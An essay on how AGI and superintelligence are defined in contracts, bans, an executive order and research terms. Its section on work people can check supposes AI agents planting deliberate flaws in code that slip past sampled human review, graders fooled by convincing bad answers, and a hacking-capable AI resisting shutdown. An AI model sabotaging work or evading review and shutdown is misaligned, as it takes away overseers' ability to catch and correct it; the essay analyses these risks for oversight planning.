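When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to commercialize OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies." Those rights would lapse if OpenAI built AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the clause through seven years of announcements. The contract became public as an exhibit in the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable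 work."

This leaves open whether "most" refers to hours of work or to the wages paid for them. A system that could do 60% of all working hours, mainly in badly paid jobs, might account for only 40% of wages, so it would be an AGI if measured by hours but not by wages.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This doesn't work as a definition of intelligence, since a narrow product could pass if it were popular enough. It works better as a contract term because accountants can measure profits, but the test was whether the systems were able to generate them, so someone still had to make a forecast.

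Until October 2025, OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which is suspect even if it is technically sound.

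Under a new agreement announced by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI and ran through 2032. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

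Suppose OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion and owed a fifth of it. Moving the date of AGI by one month would change the amount owed by more than $800 million. Reasonable people disagree by years about that date, so the panel could have moved tens of billions of dollars by choosing between two defensible readings of one sentence.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) says the payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. When Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the "AGI era" four months later, no payment seems to have depended on whether he was right.

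### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks."

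Anyone using this wording as a test would have to make several more decisions. If "all humans" means every individual, the threshold is close to the top level of Morris and colleagues' grid. If it means people working together, the threshold is closer to the 20,000 experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition. "Essentially all" also leaves the number of allowed exceptions open. A system that beats everyone at 970 of 1,000 tasks passes if the rule allows 5% exceptions and fails if it allows 1%.

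A bigger problem is that a ban on development has to take effect before the system exists, but the description fits only a finished system, and developers can't reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. A law would need something that regulators can measure in advance, such as computing power. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year. If they're right, after three years the same number of operations can do what once took 27 times as many, and regulators would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year to keep it at the same level of ability.

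These objections would apply to a draft law, but the statement isn't presented as one. It describes clearly enough what its signers want to stop. People can support it and still want AI that designs drugs or teaches children. But it would not cover narrow dangers such as the "pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues define separately.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Three other proposals, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. A regulator can find that a model is dangerous without deciding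 whether it is superintelligent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. This plan needs several thresholds above human level instead of a single one where ASI begins. It would also need a way to measure general ability in that range, which nobody has yet.

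### One name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI." The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system, including an ordinary spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

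The order argues that today's systems do far more than the old name suggests, and Trump calls the new name "a much more accurate term." Even if the new name suits the best systems, it leaves the government without a word for what the *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit, because a law banning superintelligence in the order's sense would also ban spam filters.

So far the effects have been mostly confusing. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science," but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence," which is roughly the term's older meaning.

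The order did not change existing law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes it as a terminology problem for people who run AI governance programs. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, and Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates the deadline as November 28. A ban would need a definition that separates superintelligence from other AI, but such a definition would undo the renaming.

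### Work that people can check

For safety, asking whether people can check a system's work is often more useful than asking whether the system is an AGI or an ASI. This matters even during training, because developers reward answers that look good to a grader. If the grader can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, training rewards both.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by putting a weak model in the place of the human grader. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured

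share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but much less when learning which chatbot answers people prefer. A student can do better than its weak teacher, but still worse than if it had been trained on correct answers. The comparison with human graders is imperfect because a small model's mistakes differ from people's, and GPT-4 had no incentive to deceive its teacher.

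Whether people can check a system's work depends heavily on the kind of work. A system could be far better than any mathematician and its proofs could still be easy to check, because software can verify every step. People would need to read only the statement of the theorem, to make sure the system had proved what they asked for. Pension advice from a much weaker system may be impossible to check for thirty years.

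Quantity matters too. Suppose agents no better than a typical programmer submit 5,000 code changes a day, and reviewers have time to read 100. If one change contains a deliberate flaw, they have a 2% chance of reading it. Even if the agents plant a flaw every day and the reviewers recognize every flaw they read, the chance that all of the flaws get through for 30 days is

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

People could check any one of these changes, but not all of them. According to AISafety.info, an AI with exceptional hacking skills might be practically impossible to shut down even if it isn't an AGI, let alone an ASI.

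An ASI would almost certainly do some work that people can't check, since it would be far better than they are at virtually everything. But many weaker systems would too, so anyone who waits for ASI before worrying about supervision will start too late. The line between work that people can and can't check also moves as tools improve. A better tool for finding flaws in code would let people check more of the code that AI systems write, without making those systems any less intelligent.

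### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Dario Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses *powerful AI* instead, for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls these copies together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

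The term is much better than AGI or ASI for describing a system at the level of a human expert that runs as an enormous number of copies. A million copies working ten times as fast as people would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. Policymakers and anyone planning to supervise the copies need to know that, but they could not infer it from the label AGI.

However, powerful AI is defined by several properties, and real systems may have only some of them. The best systems of 2026 have solved problems that no mathematician had, and companies run them in large numbers, but they still show poor judgment in much of the work a good researcher does. The definition doesn't specify how many properties are enough. It would also work badly in a contract, because two companies could argue for years about whether a model was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

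Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines *transformative AI* as AI with at least as large an impact on society as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, whatever its abilities are. The term covers a collection of narrow systems that changes the whole economy, even if none of them is an AGI, but not an AGI that stays in a laboratory or that nobody can afford to run.

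Definitions based on effects are attractive for contracts because people can measure effects. OpenAI's $100 billion test was one such definition. But effects are the wrong thing to measure for a ban or a safety rule, because they come too late. If the world economy started to grow by 30% a year instead of 3%, it would double in under three years instead of about 23. Statisticians would probably want at least a year or two of data to be sure of the change, and by then the economy might be 50% larger. Effects also depend on laws and customs, so the same model could transform one country and have little effect in another.

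### Milestones in the automation of research

Karnofsky also proposed a narrower term, PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." AISafety.info summarizes his argument that an AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive change, even if it were not an AGI. A milestone defined by research automation describes such a system better than either AGI or ASI.

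Milestones can also be used to trigger decisions before a change is complete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or if it can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. The second trigger may be close. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about six months. But the horizon is the length of task that AI completes only half the time, and few employers would consider that reliable enough to count as completing the work.

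Whether the first trigger has been met depends on what people count. Anthropic's figures for AI's share of approved code (over 80%) and of lightly supervised research (26%) fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so whoever writes such a trigger has to specify the measure.

The companies also hold the data on research automation. Sarma and colleagues want them to track it in standard formats, but warn that no company may want to be the first to publish the figures, because doing so could help competitors or attract regulators. A milestone that only the developer can see has the same weakness as an AGI clause that only OpenAI's board could trigger. Research automation is also a poor guide to when AI could threaten most people's jobs, which could happen well before or long after it automates research.

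### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Yann LeCun and three co-authors object to the "general" in AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), they argue that people are not general intelligences, and that researchers should aim for AI that is superhuman at specialized tasks. Their term, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, means AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also supply useful skills that people lack.

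This definition works well for a system that lacks a skill today but could learn it next week. People judging whether such a system is an AGI have to decide how much the missing skill counts against it. Under this definition, only the ability to learn the skill matters, which is closer to what an employer wants to know about a new hire.

Still, "can learn" needs a limit on time and cost. Otherwise a system that would take a century to learn bookkeeping might qualify. Someone must also decide which tasks are important, so the term is no easier to write into a contract than AGI is. It does point to a real safety problem, since tests before release can't cover skills that a system learns afterward. But the term applies only to superhuman performance, so it leaves out a system that is as good as a typical worker and much cheaper, which is what most people who worry about their jobs have in mind.

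### Toner's advice to describe events

Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it could still declare that AGI had been reached, recommends giving up the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful in the early 2000s, when AI was far from all of them and everyone understood that AGI meant something much broader than a spam filter. Today's systems exceed some definitions and fall well short of others, so listeners take the word to mean different things. In her view it stopped being useful as early as 2022.

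Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to predict that AI will get much better, or that everything will change once it reaches some point. She thinks people making the first prediction can say "far more capable than what we have today," while those making the second should name the point and explain why it matters. Her examples of such points include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that deserves moral consideration, and *self-sufficient AI*, which no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

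The last of these terms separates AI systems that depend on people from those that don't, a distinction that AGI and ASI don't make. A system could excel at every cognitive task but still need people to keep the power on, so people could in principle turn it off. A less intelligent system that controlled mines, power plants and chip factories might not need people at all. That difference should matter to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

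Concrete events are also good contract terms, because both sides can tell whether they have happened. But the clearest events tend to come last. Toner suggests describing vivid outcomes, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Nobody would dispute such growth, but a government that waited for it would miss its chance to prepare. Earlier milestones, such as AI becoming "as adaptable as humans", are often as vague as the term "AGI" they would replace.

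### The case for two rough words

None of these replacements covers every use of AGI and ASI, which is one reason to keep the old terms. Another is that a distinction can be useful without a sharp border. Children become adults gradually, but the distinction is still useful, and legislators set an age of adulthood when the law needs a border. People accept that children and adults differ even though the exact age is arbitrary. Legislators could likewise set a testable threshold for ASI without claiming that it marks a natural break.

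In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz uses the two terms to separate people who, he argues, should want different policies. Those who expect AGI but not ASI think AI will do most digital work, while daily life changes about as much as it did between 1926 and 2026. They have good reason to support more safety testing, transparency and liability rules. Those who expect AI to do approximately everything better than people may also want measures with serious drawbacks, such as an international pause. The two groups can see that they disagree without knowing exactly where ASI begins.

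Toner accepts part of this defense. She thinks the term "superintelligence" is still useful because what it describes is far beyond today's systems, as AGI was far beyond the systems of twenty years ago. A reader replied that misleading definitions of ASI were already spreading, and the White House order supports the reader's pessimism.

The defense works best for arguments about where AI is heading, because a listener can ask what the speaker means. It works badly for a contract or a ban, because the parties may have strong reasons to interpret the terms differently. It is also weaker if ASI follows AGI within months, because policies designed for AGI would then have to work for ASI too.
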